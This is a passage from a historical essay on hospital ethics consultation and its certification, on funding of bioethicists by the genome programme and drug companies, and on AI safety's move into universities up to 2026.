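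The requirement came from the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals. It probably dates from 1992, though Baker gives 1988. *Ethics Consultation* (1997), a report by the American Medical Association's ethics council, quotes the 1992 accreditation manual, which told hospitals to have "a mechanism for the consideration of ethical issues". The Hastings Center's *Where is Clinical Ethics in the Revised Hospital Accreditation Standards?* also gives 1992 as the first year and describes the standard as a response to the Cruzan case, in which the US Supreme Court ruled in 1990 on a Missouri family's request to stop tube feeding.

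The 1992 requirement cannot have led most hospitals to create ethics committees if 60 percent already had one in 1985, though *The Joint Commission's Updated Ethics Standards Spark Debate* (2023) repeats this common view. Surveys from the 1990s found committees in 66 to 70 percent of hospitals, only slightly more than in 1985, though the American Medical Association noted that informal estimates were much higher. The requirement probably mainly kept existing committees in place and led reluctant hospitals to create them.

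It also required very little. *From the Editors*, a journal editorial on the new standard, explains that an ethics committee, a forum, a consultation service or some combination would satisfy it, as long as patients had access. Cynthia Barnard, a vice president at Northwestern Memorial HealthCare in Chicago, recalled in 2023 that in 30 years of inspections the Joint Commission's surveyors had usually not mentioned ethics, and that none had ever asked her about the training of the people who gave ethics advice.

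Ethics services still relied on the rule to get recognition and money from their hospitals, as the Hastings Center essay explains. Many bioethicists were alarmed when the Joint Commission dropped the requirement from its revised standards in early 2023, apparently without consulting them. The Joint Commission restored it that August, after protests. Its *Requirement for addressing ethical issues* presents the change as reinforcing a longstanding expectation, not as a new rule. The Joint Commission (2025) has since announced that it eliminated 48 percent of the hospital requirements it uses to check compliance with federal rules, so the wording may have changed again.

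### What happens in a consultation

*Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2017–2018 survey of hospitals, and its figures show how a typical case might go. Suppose an old man on a ventilator can no longer speak. His doctor thinks he is dying and wants to stop treatment. One daughter agrees, but the other insists that he would have wanted everything done.

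A nurse upset by the dispute calls the ethics service. Nearly all services let anyone involved in a case request a consultation without the doctor's permission. About half require someone to notify the doctor in charge. Only a quarter require anyone to notify the patient or the person who decides for him, so a consultation can begin without the family knowing.

At most hospitals a small team takes the case, typically four people, who might be a doctor, a nurse, a social worker and a chaplain. Almost all teams read the patient's record and talk to the staff. Fewer talk to the patient or family. Seventy percent of services said they did so often or always, and 63 percent said they often or always saw the patient. The team then tries to establish who has the legal right to decide, what the man used to say about such treatment, and whether his doctors agree about his chances. Many teams discuss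 the case in terms of the four principles that bioethicists have taught since the 1970s. The team may also meet with the daughters and the staff.

At the end of a consultation, teams recommended a single best course of action in 46 percent of cases, described a range of acceptable ones in about half, and made no recommendation in the remaining 4 percent. They wrote a note in the patient's medical record about 80 percent of the time, but many notes were brief.

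The team cannot switch off the ventilator, order the doctor to do it, or take the decision away from the person with the legal right to make it. If the daughters still disagree, the doctor can keep talking to them, look for another hospital that will take the patient, or ask a court to decide. The note may still put pressure on the doctor to follow the advice.

Israel gave its committees more power by making their decisions legally binding in the Patients' Rights Act of 1996. This was of little use in hospitals without a working committee, and in 2015 the state comptroller reported that hospitals had widely failed to put the law into practice. In 2018 the health ministry issued a directive to standardise how committees work (Paz, Peled-Raz and colleagues, 2026, *From statutory mandate to institutional integration*).

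### Two national surveys

Ellen Fox, a physician, led the first large national survey of ethics consultation in 1999 and 2000 and published it with two colleagues in 2007. The second survey repeated many of its questions so that researchers could compare the results.

| | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with an ethics consultation service | 81% | 86% |
| Case consultations a year, nationwide | 35,000 | 68,000 |
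| Median consultations a year per service | 3 | 3 |
| People who took part in consultations | 29,000 | 27,000 |
| Of these, with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics | 5% | 8% |
| Of these, who had learned without formal supervision | 45% | 41% |
| Services with a formal process of evaluation | 28% | 19% |
| Hospitals where the respondent thought funding was sufficient | 83% | 57% |

The number of consultations nearly doubled, but almost all the growth was in hospitals with 400 or more beds. The typical hospital with more than 500 beds handled 32 cases a year. Half of all general hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. The median ethics service in these hospitals handled one case a year, and more than a quarter handled none. Youngner's group found a median of about one case a year for ethics committees in the early 1980s.

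Bioethics has done well in large teaching hospitals and badly in small ones by Callahan's test, which is how much doctors call on it. Some small hospitals may have few disputes that need outside advice. But people who advise on one case a year get little practice, and the patient has no way of knowing this.

The share of people with advanced training rose from 5 to 8 percent, a change small enough that it could be due to chance. Doctors and nurses each made up about a quarter of those who gave advice, and people the hospitals described as ethicists made up 2 percent. Fox and colleagues suggest that efforts to improve quality since 2007 had mainly reached large hospitals with links to academic bioethicists.

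These figures come from one person at each hospital, usually answering from memory, and 77 percent of the hospitals took part. Fox runs a firm that advises hospitals on ethics, so she would benefit if they took the subject more seriously. This is not a strong reason to doubt the results, since the people who answered were describing their own services and had more reason to make them look good than bad.

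### Trials and the problem of measuring good advice

Lawrence Schneiderman, a physician at the University of California, San Diego, led the best-known trial of ethics consultation, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2003. He and his colleagues randomly assigned 551 intensive-care patients at seven American hospitals to an offer of ethics consultation or to usual care. In each case, people disagreed about treatment because of their values.

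The two groups had similar death rates. Among patients who died in the hospital, those in the consultation group spent about three fewer days there, about one and a half fewer days in intensive care, and less time on ventilators. Of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives who gave their views, 87 percent said the consultations were helpful.

Comparing only the patients who died is risky, because the consultations might have affected who died. The similar death rates make this less worrying, and the trial is still good evidence that advice can shorten a dispute in an intensive care unit.

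In a trial published in 2014, William Andereck and colleagues randomised 384 patients who had been in intensive care for at least five days at a San Francisco hospital. An ethicist took up the cases in one group without waiting for a request. This did not significantly shorten stays or reduce costs. The results may differ from Schneiderman's because his patients were all in the middle of a conflict, whereas many of Andereck's had simply been in intensive care for a long time, so an ethicist may have had nothing to resolve. The trial also took place at only one hospital, which limits the evidence it provides.

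Even a clear result would not show whether the advice was good. A reduction in days in intensive care is a benefit if the patient did not want the treatment or suffered from it without any prospect of recovery, but the same reduction is a harm if a consultant wore down a family that knew what the patient wanted. Hospitals often save money when patients die sooner, so an ethics service that promotes itself by citing shorter stays gives families a reason to distrust it.

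Families who want treatment to continue may also come from different backgrounds than the people advising them. The Hastings Center essay cites a 2017 study at an academic medical centre of relatives who kept asking for resuscitation that was considered futile under hospital policy. About 42 percent were nonwhite and 47 percent were born abroad, which the essay describes as disproportionate. If consultations shorten treatment more for such patients than for others, an average across all patients won't show it.

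Later research has mostly measured other outcomes. *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review, includes interviews and questionnaires from a Dutch mental health institution and a study of 53 cancer patients in a New York intensive care unit. In a Nashville study, the ethicist who gave the consultations helped evaluate them. Satisfaction is easy to ask about, but a doctor may be satisfied because the consultant agreed with him. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients*, a recent study, still cites Schneiderman's work as evidence that consultations can reduce unwanted treatment.

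The harshest verdict after the first Fox survey appeared came from the physician Howard Brody, who said, "If ethics committees were a drug, they would not be approved," according to Bioethics Today's *AJOB article at center of focus on hospital ethics consultation*. The comparison is a little unfair because hospitals also hold family meetings and employ chaplains without requiring trials first, although chaplains do not usually recommend when to stop treatment.

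*The Failure of the Consult Model* (2007) drew a different conclusion from the same survey and suggested replacing consultation with mediation. A mediator helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement rather than telling them the right answer. Mediation would reduce the problem of judging the advice, but a hospital would still need to know whether the mediator was any good.

### The certificate

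In 1998 three older groups merged to form the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, the main professional society in the field. That year it published a statement of core competencies for ethics consultation, which it revised in 2011. The competencies include skills, such as running a meeting between angry relatives and doctors, and knowledge, such as health law and the hospital's policies. At first the guidance was voluntary and the society did not certify anyone.

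Fox (2016) describes the 2007 survey as a wake-up call that led to several national efforts to improve quality. In 2014 the society adopted a code of ethics for consultants. Baker had proposed a code for bioethicists in 2005, but Tom Beauchamp objected that nobody was sure who counted as a bioethicist. The society also developed a way to assess consultants from portfolios of their work, but later settled on a written examination.

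The examination began in 2018 and is based on a 2017 study of what consultants do. People who pass it may call themselves Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified, or HEC-C. Candidates need documented experience but no particular degree, and they must renew the certificate by continuing to practise or retaking the examination. *Developing, Administering, and Scoring the Healthcare Ethics Consultant Certification Examination* (Bruce, Feudtner and colleagues, 2019) reports that the society pays for the commission that awards the certificate but does not control the commission's essential decisions.

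*Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* (2023) reported that 779 people had earned the certificate by June 2023. On August 2, 2026, the public directory listed 1,010. That is less than 4 percent of the 27,000 people who Fox and colleagues estimated had taken part in consultations in a single year. Certified consultants probably handle a larger share of cases than that, because they are more likely to work in big hospitals.

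No law requires a consultant to have the certificate, and no licensing board decides who may give this advice. In *One Letter Apart*, Fox, who holds the HEC-C and led the surveys, describes coming across a rival credential called HCEC-C. A private education company awards it to people who complete its courses, which have open-book exams, and requires no hours of practice. The company's directory listed only one person. Fox thinks hospitals will have to decide which credentials to recognise, as they already do with competing certificates in resuscitation.

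### What an examination can test

Supporters of certification point to the uneven quality of consultations. A consultant who learned the work alone may give a family wrong information about the law, or forget to ask what the patient wanted. The family cannot check the consultant's background and may not know that they can refuse the advice. Fox warns that poor consultations might harm patients and that hardly anyone oversees them. With certification, a hospital would at least know that a consultant understood the basics. Some ethicists also want the Joint Commission to ask about qualifications, which would give hospitals a reason to pay for trained staff.

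Barnard points out that there are not enough trained ethicists for every hospital. A strict rule could leave a rural hospital with no service. Several small hospitals could share a certified consultant by telephone, but an outsider would know less about the staff and the community.

Charles Bosk, a sociologist who spent years studying how doctors work, had a more basic objection. According to Klugman, in *Is Health Ethics A Profession?*, Bosk saw no basis for the ethicist's moral authority. He thought ethicists had been forced into this role when patients suddenly had to make more decisions about their own care. Giles Scofield, a lawyer and long-standing critic of ethics consultation, has argued that consultants claim an expertise they cannot demonstrate. Medical examiners can test whether a candidate recognises a heart attack because doctors agree on what one looks like, but ethicists do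 not agree on whether a doctor may refuse treatment that a family demands.

Supporters can reply that the examination tests whether consultants know the law, can find the person entitled to decide and can explain the options fairly, not whether they are morally right. This is a good answer for much of the work, since many disputes are misunderstandings about a patient's prognosis or wishes. It is weaker for the 46 percent of cases in which teams recommend a single best course, because a family may then take the certificate as a sign of moral expertise, which the examination cannot establish.

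Basing the examination on a study of existing practice also has a drawback, because such a study shows what the job involves but not whether consultants do it well. A written test cannot show how someone behaves with a frightened family. Reviewing a portfolio of real cases gives better evidence of this, but it takes more time and reviewers may disagree.

Klugman opposes making bioethics a profession for another reason. In his account, a senior figure told a student that she would never work in the field without a philosophy degree, and a doctor told a candidate for a hospital post that he would never get such a job without a medical degree. Each speaker wanted the qualification that people like himself had. The certificate avoids this problem by accepting candidates from any discipline. Those who set standards for AI auditors will also have to decide whether to do this. Pay may still favour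 some disciplines. In a 2008 salary survey that Klugman cites, members of the society with medical degrees earned about $159,000 and those with doctorates about $96,000.

Klugman also worries about ethicists' independence. They are always guests in someone else's institution, he writes, and he cites the view that they are loyal to whoever pays them. If they gain official control over ethics, staff may see them as "the ethics police" and stop confiding in them. Carl Elliott, the critic of review boards, thinks many people in the field resist becoming a profession for this reason.

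The loss of the outsider's freedom matters, but certification is not its main cause. Most people who give ethics advice in hospitals are already doctors, nurses, social workers and administrators there, and in Fox's second survey only 4 percent were lay people. A nurse who volunteers for the committee has as much reason to avoid offending the head of surgery as a salaried ethicist does. A certificate could help a little if a consultant dismissed over unwelcome advice could use it to find another job, but it would not stop the hospital from dismissing her. The job security that Véliz proposed for committee members would protect her better, but neither the examination nor the accreditation standard requires it.

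## Bioethicists paid by genome science and drug companies, 1990 to today

The Hastings Center at first refused company money and relied on grants from foundations and the government. From 1990, the government gave bioethicists a fixed share of its genome research budget, and drug and biotechnology companies increasingly paid them for advice and supported their centres. Both arrangements made bioethicists financially dependent on the science they were supposed to question.

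### A fixed share of the genome budget

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, set out to read the complete sequence of human DNA. Its planners knew that eugenics, the attempt to improve the human race by controlling who has children, had led to forced sterilisation in America and helped inspire the Holocaust. They also expected insurers and employers to misuse genetic test results. In October 1988 James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the project's first head at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of the budget would pay for research on its social effects. That research became the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications programme, or ELSI.

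NIH first gave 3 percent of its genome budget to research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), and raised the share to 5 percent in 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The Department of Energy, the Human Genome Project's other main American sponsor, set nothing aside until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989, after which it gave 3 percent. In 1993 Congress passed a law requiring NIH to give at least 5 percent.

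Annual spending on ELSI by what is now the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that runs the programme, rose from $1.57 million in fiscal 1990 to about $22 million in 2020. ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) gives $23.53 million for 2023. By the end of fiscal 1999 the institute had spent more than $58 million and the Department of Energy $18.2 million. If the institute's spending rose steadily between the years with known figures, its total had reached roughly $450 million by 2023. ELSI now probably spends more in a year than early donors spent on starting the field of bioethics, though inflation accounts for part of the difference. Nancy Wexler, a psychologist who chaired ELSI's first group of advisers, called it "the largest biomedical ethics program in this country and probably in the world".

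ELSI researchers have written thousands of articles and books. The programme has also paid to train new scholars, spending about $4 million on this in 2020, and has supported research centres at several universities. Canada, Norway, the Netherlands and South Korea set up similar programmes. Casiraghi describes 2002 to 2012 as a golden decade for this kind of research in Europe.

ELSI's clearest influence on law was in insurance. In the early 1990s one of its task forces sent recommendations on genetic information to the White House group planning health care reform. The reform bill failed, but a 1996 law stopped health insurers from treating a genetic risk as an existing illness. Dolan and colleagues also credit ELSI research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, and to the evidence behind a Supreme Court ruling against patents on natural DNA. Dolan works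 at a centre that the programme funds, and other groups also campaigned for these changes, so it is hard to know how much ELSI added. Dolan and colleagues are themselves fairly cautious, and call ELSI research an "upstream contributor".

### Research without a route into decisions

The insurance task force belonged to the ELSI working group, a panel of outside experts that could propose policies as well as advise on grants. Francis Collins, the geneticist who succeeded Watson in 1993, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics early in 1996. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest. She accused his office of interfering with the group's budget and public statements, and said he had added a genome scientist as a voting member without consulting the group. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had to have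 limits because it was not a free-standing commission.

Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to be independent of the genome centre. He also thought it absurd to spend 95 percent of the money on sequencing and 5 percent on studying the consequences, and suggested splitting it equally. Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy ordered an outside review instead. The reviewers recommended one committee to plan ELSI research and another, in the office of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, to advise on genetics policy. The remaining members of the working group resigned, and the advisers who came after them dealt mainly with grants.

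Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins wanted to get rid of a troublesome group or whether its policy work moved elsewhere. The second explanation has some support, because the department set up advisory committees on genetics, and a report by one of them carried ELSI findings to the Supreme Court. But that committee closed in 2011. ELSI researchers could influence policy only while some other body wanted their findings. The programme's advisers reported in 2005 that it could not by law make specific policy recommendations to Congress or the government. A House committee had seen the same weakness in 1992 and proposed a commission that would take some of the ELSI money.

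Andrews reported a remark by Watson suggesting that he had intended this from the start. She said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", headed by the former child star Shirley Temple Black. Watson may have been joking, and Andrews was hardly a neutral witness after her resignation. If he did plan this, the plan failed at first, since the insurance task force began its work in the programme's first years.

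A more basic criticism is that ELSI never asked whether the genome project should go ahead. The topics it listed for applicants in 1990 included insurance, adoption, genetic counselling, patents and the history of eugenics. Applicants had plenty to criticise within these topics, but nearly all of them concerned how people would use genetic information once they had it. Some bioethicists had worried from the beginning that the money would turn their colleagues' attention "downstream", from the project to its applications. It would be unreasonable to expect a grant programme inside the project to decide whether the project should exist. That decision belonged to Congress, which had no other official body of ethicists to ask because the President's Commission and Congress's own bioethics committee had both closed.

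ELSI does give researchers some independence. In 2020 about two-thirds of its money went to projects that researchers had proposed themselves. The legal minimum also protects the programme from officials who dislike it. In May 2026 officials at the genome institute proposed renewing the ELSI grants for up to five years with only minor changes, according to NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026). However, the law guarantees ELSI a share of genome funding and not a fixed sum, so its researchers have a financial interest in the growth of genome science.

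### Gifts and fees from companies

No law or fixed formula determined company funding of bioethics. In *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001), the bioethicist Carl Elliott described how company money was spreading through his field. He reported that a $1 million gift from SmithKline Beecham paid for a genetics programme at Stanford's bioethics centre, and that the Midwest Bioethics Center had $587,870 from the Aventis Pharmaceuticals Foundation for its Research Integrity Project. Harold Shapiro received a director's salary from Dow Chemical while he chaired Bill Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission. The American Medical Association was planning a $590,000 campaign, funded by drug companies, to teach doctors about the ethics of accepting the companies' gifts.

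The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Bioethics had at least nine corporate supporters, including Pfizer, Monsanto and Geron, a biotechnology company. Its director, Arthur Caplan, advised doctors not to take gifts from the drug industry, but he consulted for drug and biotechnology companies himself. Dow, DuPont and Monsanto also paid the centre to develop a code of ethics for agricultural biotechnology, and industry officials sat on the committee writing it. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, criticised this arrangement in 2002.

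Caplan defended company funding of bioethics. He compared it to magazines accepting advertising and said the main problem was that there was not enough of it, according to First Things' *The Best Bioethics That Money Can Buy*. Daniel Callahan called the situation "semi-scandalous". He thought companies were clever enough to shop around for ethicists who would approve of their plans.

### The Prozac issue

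By then the Hastings Center was accepting company money too. In 2000 its journal, the *Hastings Center Report*, published a special issue on Prozac, which Elliott had helped put together. Several contributors worried that doctors were prescribing antidepressants to people who were not clinically depressed. The psychiatrist David Healy went further and argued that the manufacturers were selling psychiatric illnesses to sell drugs. He had also published research suggesting that Prozac might make some patients more likely to kill themselves, and had testified against its manufacturer, Eli Lilly. Lilly then stopped its annual gift of $25,000, the Center's largest annual corporate donation, and gave the special issue as its reason.

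This is the clearest case of a company using money to punish bioethicists, but it also shows that the punishment could fail. The editors had published the issue without regard to Lilly's reaction. The sum was also small, even compared with the Center's budget in the 1970s. Some bioethicists found this reassuring. Others thought that editors forced to choose between an article and a donor would eventually choose the donor.

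A few months later a Toronto psychiatric centre withdrew a job offer to Healy, shortly after he gave a lecture there that mentioned Prozac and suicide. The centre had received $1.5 million from Lilly, and the programme Healy was going to direct got 52 percent of its funding from companies. Its officials said Lilly had nothing to do with the decision, and Elliott acknowledges that nobody can know. He argues that a company with this much money in an institution doesn't need to make threats, because administrators can already guess what would upset it.

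### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

A lawsuit against the University of Pennsylvania raised a different question about Caplan's independence. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disease, died in a gene therapy trial there. James Wilson, who directed the institute that ran the trial, had founded Genovo, a company that helped pay for the institute's research and hoped to profit from it. Caplan had advised the researchers to recruit adults with mild disease rather than dying babies, because he thought desperate parents could not give free consent. Gelsinger's family sued in 2000 and named Caplan among the defendants. The university settled that year, so no court ruled on his advice.

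The case is weak evidence that company money influences bioethicists. Genovo does not appear in Elliott's list of companies that supported Caplan's centre, and Caplan's argument was a standard one about consent, similar to the National Commission's worry that prisoners could not choose freely. But he was advising colleagues at his own university on a trial whose leader had a financial interest in Genovo. His advice also shifted the risk from babies who were likely to die to volunteers who could live with their disease. Ethicists can reasonably disagree about that choice, so it would be hard to prove that anyone's interests affected it.

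### Company ethics boards

Some companies set up their own ethics boards. Geron, which had paid for the research that produced the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998, recruited the theologian Karen Lebacqz to its board. Advanced Cell Technology, which wanted to clone human embryos for their cells, recruited Ronald Green of Dartmouth College. Some board members took fees and others worked for free. Green and his colleagues answered their critics in *Overseeing Research on Therapeutic Cloning* (*Hastings Center Report*, 2002).

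Michael West founded Geron and later ran Advanced Cell Technology, so he knew both boards from the company's side. He said people wrongly assume ethics panels follow agreed rules, as accountants do, when "there are no ground rules" and everything depends on whom the company picks. De Vries and Keirns quote his remark in *Does Money Make Bioethics go 'Round?* as evidence that companies choose experts who will suit their goals. Glenn McGee, a colleague of Caplan's, called corporate ethics boards "rubber stamps" after resigning from one, according to Christianity Today's *Wanna Buy a Bioethicist?* (2001).

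These boards did give bioethicists access to research that no public body was reviewing. Advanced Cell Technology's work on embryos was private, and the federal rules on human subjects did not count an embryo in a dish as a subject. Without a company board, there might have been no outside discussion of it. Brian (2012), in a dissertation on the subject, calls such boards an important innovation in governing new technologies. But a company could choose its board's members, decide what to show them and ignore their advice, whereas it could not ignore a refusal from a federally required review board.

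### The case for taking the money

The social ethicist Laurie Zoloth was president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities when Elliott's article appeared. She pointed out that bioethicists had spent years urging drug companies to think about ethics, and that many did not want to help now that the companies were asking. Hospitals already paid ethicists for advice. "All money comes from somewhere," she says in *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves*. She wanted consultants to disclose their clients and to work in groups so that they would be accountable to colleagues.

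Zoloth worried less about money than about other rewards. She said a tenured professor can easily work for nothing but still gains access to power and secrets, and material for a career. This weakens the case for limiting fees, because a limit would leave those other rewards in place.

In 2002 a task force of ten bioethicists, including Zoloth and Caplan, defended paid consulting. In *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubler and colleagues, 2002), the task force accepted that bioethicists could advise companies as long as they disclosed the work and kept their fees within limits. Two professional societies had convened the group but did not endorse its conclusions. At least two members, Caplan and Nancy Dubler, had served on company advisory boards, so they had an interest in the rules they were writing. They also knew what the work involved, which most critics did not.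 Youngner and Arnold (2002), in *Who Will Watch the Watchers?*, called the report's publication in the field's leading journal "troubling".

Disclosure was rare at the time. CSPI found that only one of 89 bioethics organisations, Caplan's centre at Penn, had a policy on outside funding and conflicts of interest on its website. Two of 53 bioethics journals had published a requirement that authors disclose conflicts. Elliott also objected that disclosures usually left out the amount, so readers could not tell a hundred dollars from hundreds of thousands.

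Another defence compared ethicists to accountants, who take money from the companies they audit but stay honest because they need a good reputation. Elliott replied that an outsider can check an audit, but nobody can tell whether an ethicist changed her mind for good reasons or for money. The comparison soon looked weaker, because the energy company Enron collapsed within months of his article and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed the next year. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited. Legal scholarship on bioethics also used the comparison. For example, *What is Wrong with "Ethics for Sale"?* (2007) compared bioethicists with lawyers and accountants.

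In *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations* (2006), the philosopher Lisa Rasmussen wrote that outright corruption was unlikely. A favourable opinion was probably not worth much to a company, and the Food and Drug Administration, not the ethicist, protected patients from dangerous drugs. She was more worried about "cherry picking", in which a company searches the published literature for a bioethicist who already agrees with it and hires her. The bioethicist then gives her honest opinion and may never learn why the company chose her. Neither disclosure nor a limit on fees prevents this. Rasmussen could not see a good remedy, because forcing companies to hire people who disagree with them might produce only constant argument.

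Disclosure lets readers discount an opinion, but it does less about the wider problem that a company can report that it consulted ethicists without saying how many it considered. Elliott wrote that ethics consultants "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs". He thought that bioethicists, like judges, needed to be financially disinterested whether or not money influenced them, so better management of conflicts was not the answer. On this view, consulting fees are wrong even if every consultant gives honest advice, just as a policeman who takes a bribe does wrong even if he still writes the ticket.

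### Does the money change what bioethicists conclude?

There is little evidence on how much companies have influenced bioethics. The best-known attempt to measure this influence, Sharp and colleagues' *Who Is Buying Bioethics Research?* (2008), looked at who had paid for empirical studies in 14 bioethics journals from 1990 to 2004. Most of the money came from the government, private foundations and universities. The researchers concluded that fears of a takeover by industry were "not supported by available empirical data".

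De Vries and Keirns, both at the University of Michigan, replied that the study had missed most of the field. Empirical studies were about 5 percent of the articles in those journals, and the other 95 percent included the moral arguments that a company might want to buy. The study also left out books, teaching, articles in medical journals, and advice that consultants never published. It relied on authors to disclose their funding, and CSPI's survey suggests that few journals required disclosure for most of the period.

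Morrissey and Walker (2012), in *Funding and Forums for ELSI Research*, examined 642 publications from 2003 to 2008 on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genomics, and recorded each one's funder, topic and methods. The survey can show whether topics varied with the funder, but not whether a grant changed anyone's mind. A convincing test would compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded bioethicists on the same question. Studies of drug trials have made this kind of comparison and found that company-sponsored trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do. The test would be harder in bioethics because there is no agreed right answer to measure the conclusions against, and a difference could mean only that companies hire people who already agree with them.

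Some bioethicists took the lack of proof as a reason to stop worrying. When Elliott criticised industry-funded ethics articles in *The Lancet* in 2005, a reply on Bioethics Today claimed there was "no evidence whatsoever" that bioethics was becoming a tool of industry, and called the Bush administration's influence the real scandal. It also complained that Elliott ignored how drug companies funded virtually every institution where bioethicists worked. This was a fair point against singling out individuals, but it undermines the claim that there was no evidence of a problem, because if nearly every institution takes the money, few people are left to notice its effects.

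### Which questions get studied

Direct pressure leaves a record, such as Lilly's letter to Hastings. The slower effects of funding are harder to see, because scholars can work on what somebody will pay for without changing their opinions. ELSI's grants, for example, have made genetics one of the best-supported subjects in bioethics. Fabi and Goldberg, whom Dolan and colleagues cite, argue that the emphasis on genetics and other new technologies neglects the needs of much of society and disproportionately harms people of colour. A review of ELSI's grants in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical or economic analyses, and Dolan and colleagues suspect that work with no use in medicine may still struggle to get money.

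Companies influenced the choice of questions more directly. By 2005 journals had published work on recruiting homeless people for research that Lilly had paid for, and work on biotechnology in poor countries that GlaxoSmithKline had paid for (Elliott 2005, *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?*). Tom Beauchamp, who helped write the Belmont Report, was first author of the paper on homeless people. These are legitimate subjects, and an author can reach an independent conclusion about them. But a company that runs drug trials has an obvious reason to fund work on how to recruit homeless people ethically, and less reason to fund a study of why volunteers are so poor.

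Companies kept supporting bioethicists despite the criticism. Pfizer later created a fellowship in bioethics, and in 2012 Elliott attacked his colleagues for accepting it. Smith (2012) reports that Elliott found it strange that drug companies had become so generous to ethicists during a period of fraud, illegal marketing and kickbacks in their industry. In his book *White Coat, Black Hat* (2010), Elliott had asked where ethicists get their authority and why companies are so willing to pay them.

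Lilly sold Xigris as a treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at $6,000 to $10,000 per patient. While trying to increase sales, the company paid for a group of doctors and bioethicists called the Values, Ethics and Rationing in Critical Care Task Force, according to Health Law Blog's *Not-So-Public Relations* (2003). Rationing in intensive care is a serious moral question that the members could study honestly without mentioning Xigris, but asking whether hospitals may deny patients an expensive drug assumes that the drug is worth having. Lilly withdrew Xigris from the market in 2011, after a large trial found that it did not save lives.

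## AI safety's move into universities, 2000 to 2026

In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. AI safety was then about sixteen years old and hardly present in computer science departments. Bioethics entered universities much sooner after it began. Georgetown opened its institute in 1971, two years after the Hastings Center was founded, and by 1984 most American medical schools required a course in bioethics.

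### Outside the universities

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers say his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction led them into the field. Transformer is a news site that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Unlike Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom had a university base, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. But he was a philosopher, and his arguments reached few of the people who built AI systems.

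In the early 2010s, people who wanted to build very capable AI for everyone's benefit found jobs at companies such as DeepMind, which offered more resources and research time than a university could. Non-profits followed. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began as a project there. Much of the discussion was on LessWrong, an online forum, and its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To post on the offshoot, researchers must win the trust of existing members; working in the field is not enough.

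Most academics avoided AI safety. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently they had dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion." Krueger thinks LessWrong's posts on transhumanism and its confident claims with little support persuaded some established researchers that its users did not realize how little they knew.

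The distance also suited people in AI safety. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons they gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences: the people they wanted to talk to were already colleagues, they did not know how to write such papers, and everyone was too busy. Some would have struggled to get in anyway, because their arguments were about machines nobody had built. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 forum post, wrote that computer science venues want authors either to show that something works or to explain a phenomenon people have already seen.

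The same commenter pointed out that universities had studied safety for years in another sense. Engineers at the University of York and elsewhere worked on hazard analysis, the kind of checking an aircraft goes through before it may fly, and applied it to machines with AI components. Few of Yudkowsky's readers knew or cared about this work. The two groups used "safety" to mean different things, and most of the degrees that now use the word grew out of the engineers' tradition.

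Yudkowsky was an outsider to machine learning, as the early bioethicists were to medicine. But he was self-taught and machine learning researchers had not asked for his help, whereas the bioethicists already had doctorates and posts in respected disciplines, and doctors had sought them out.

### Students and fellowships

The change came with language models, which gave researchers something to run experiments on. In a 2023 post, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam reported that one faculty member wanted to design a course that included AI safety and that four others were reading about it. Saphra now calls the subject "super, super hot" among students.

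Fellowships outside the universities trained many of the newcomers. The best known, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), matches people early in their careers with experienced mentors. According to Transformer, its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. BlueDot Impact runs a free 30-hour online course in technical AI safety for people who already know how to do research. At MIT, a student group called MAIA has its own curriculum, which covers topics including deceptive AI, tort law and American export controls.

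These programmes recruit and sort people as a graduate school does, but they award no degrees and depend on a few donors. They trained much of AI safety's second generation, whereas bioethics trained its second generation inside a university. The Kennedy Institute at Georgetown had 55 graduate students within three years of opening.

### Counting the field

One estimate put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at 400 in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Of the 2025 total, roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. University groups accounted for about 130 of the technical staff, or about a fifth. The estimate adds up staff counts for 115 organisations, often guessed from their websites.

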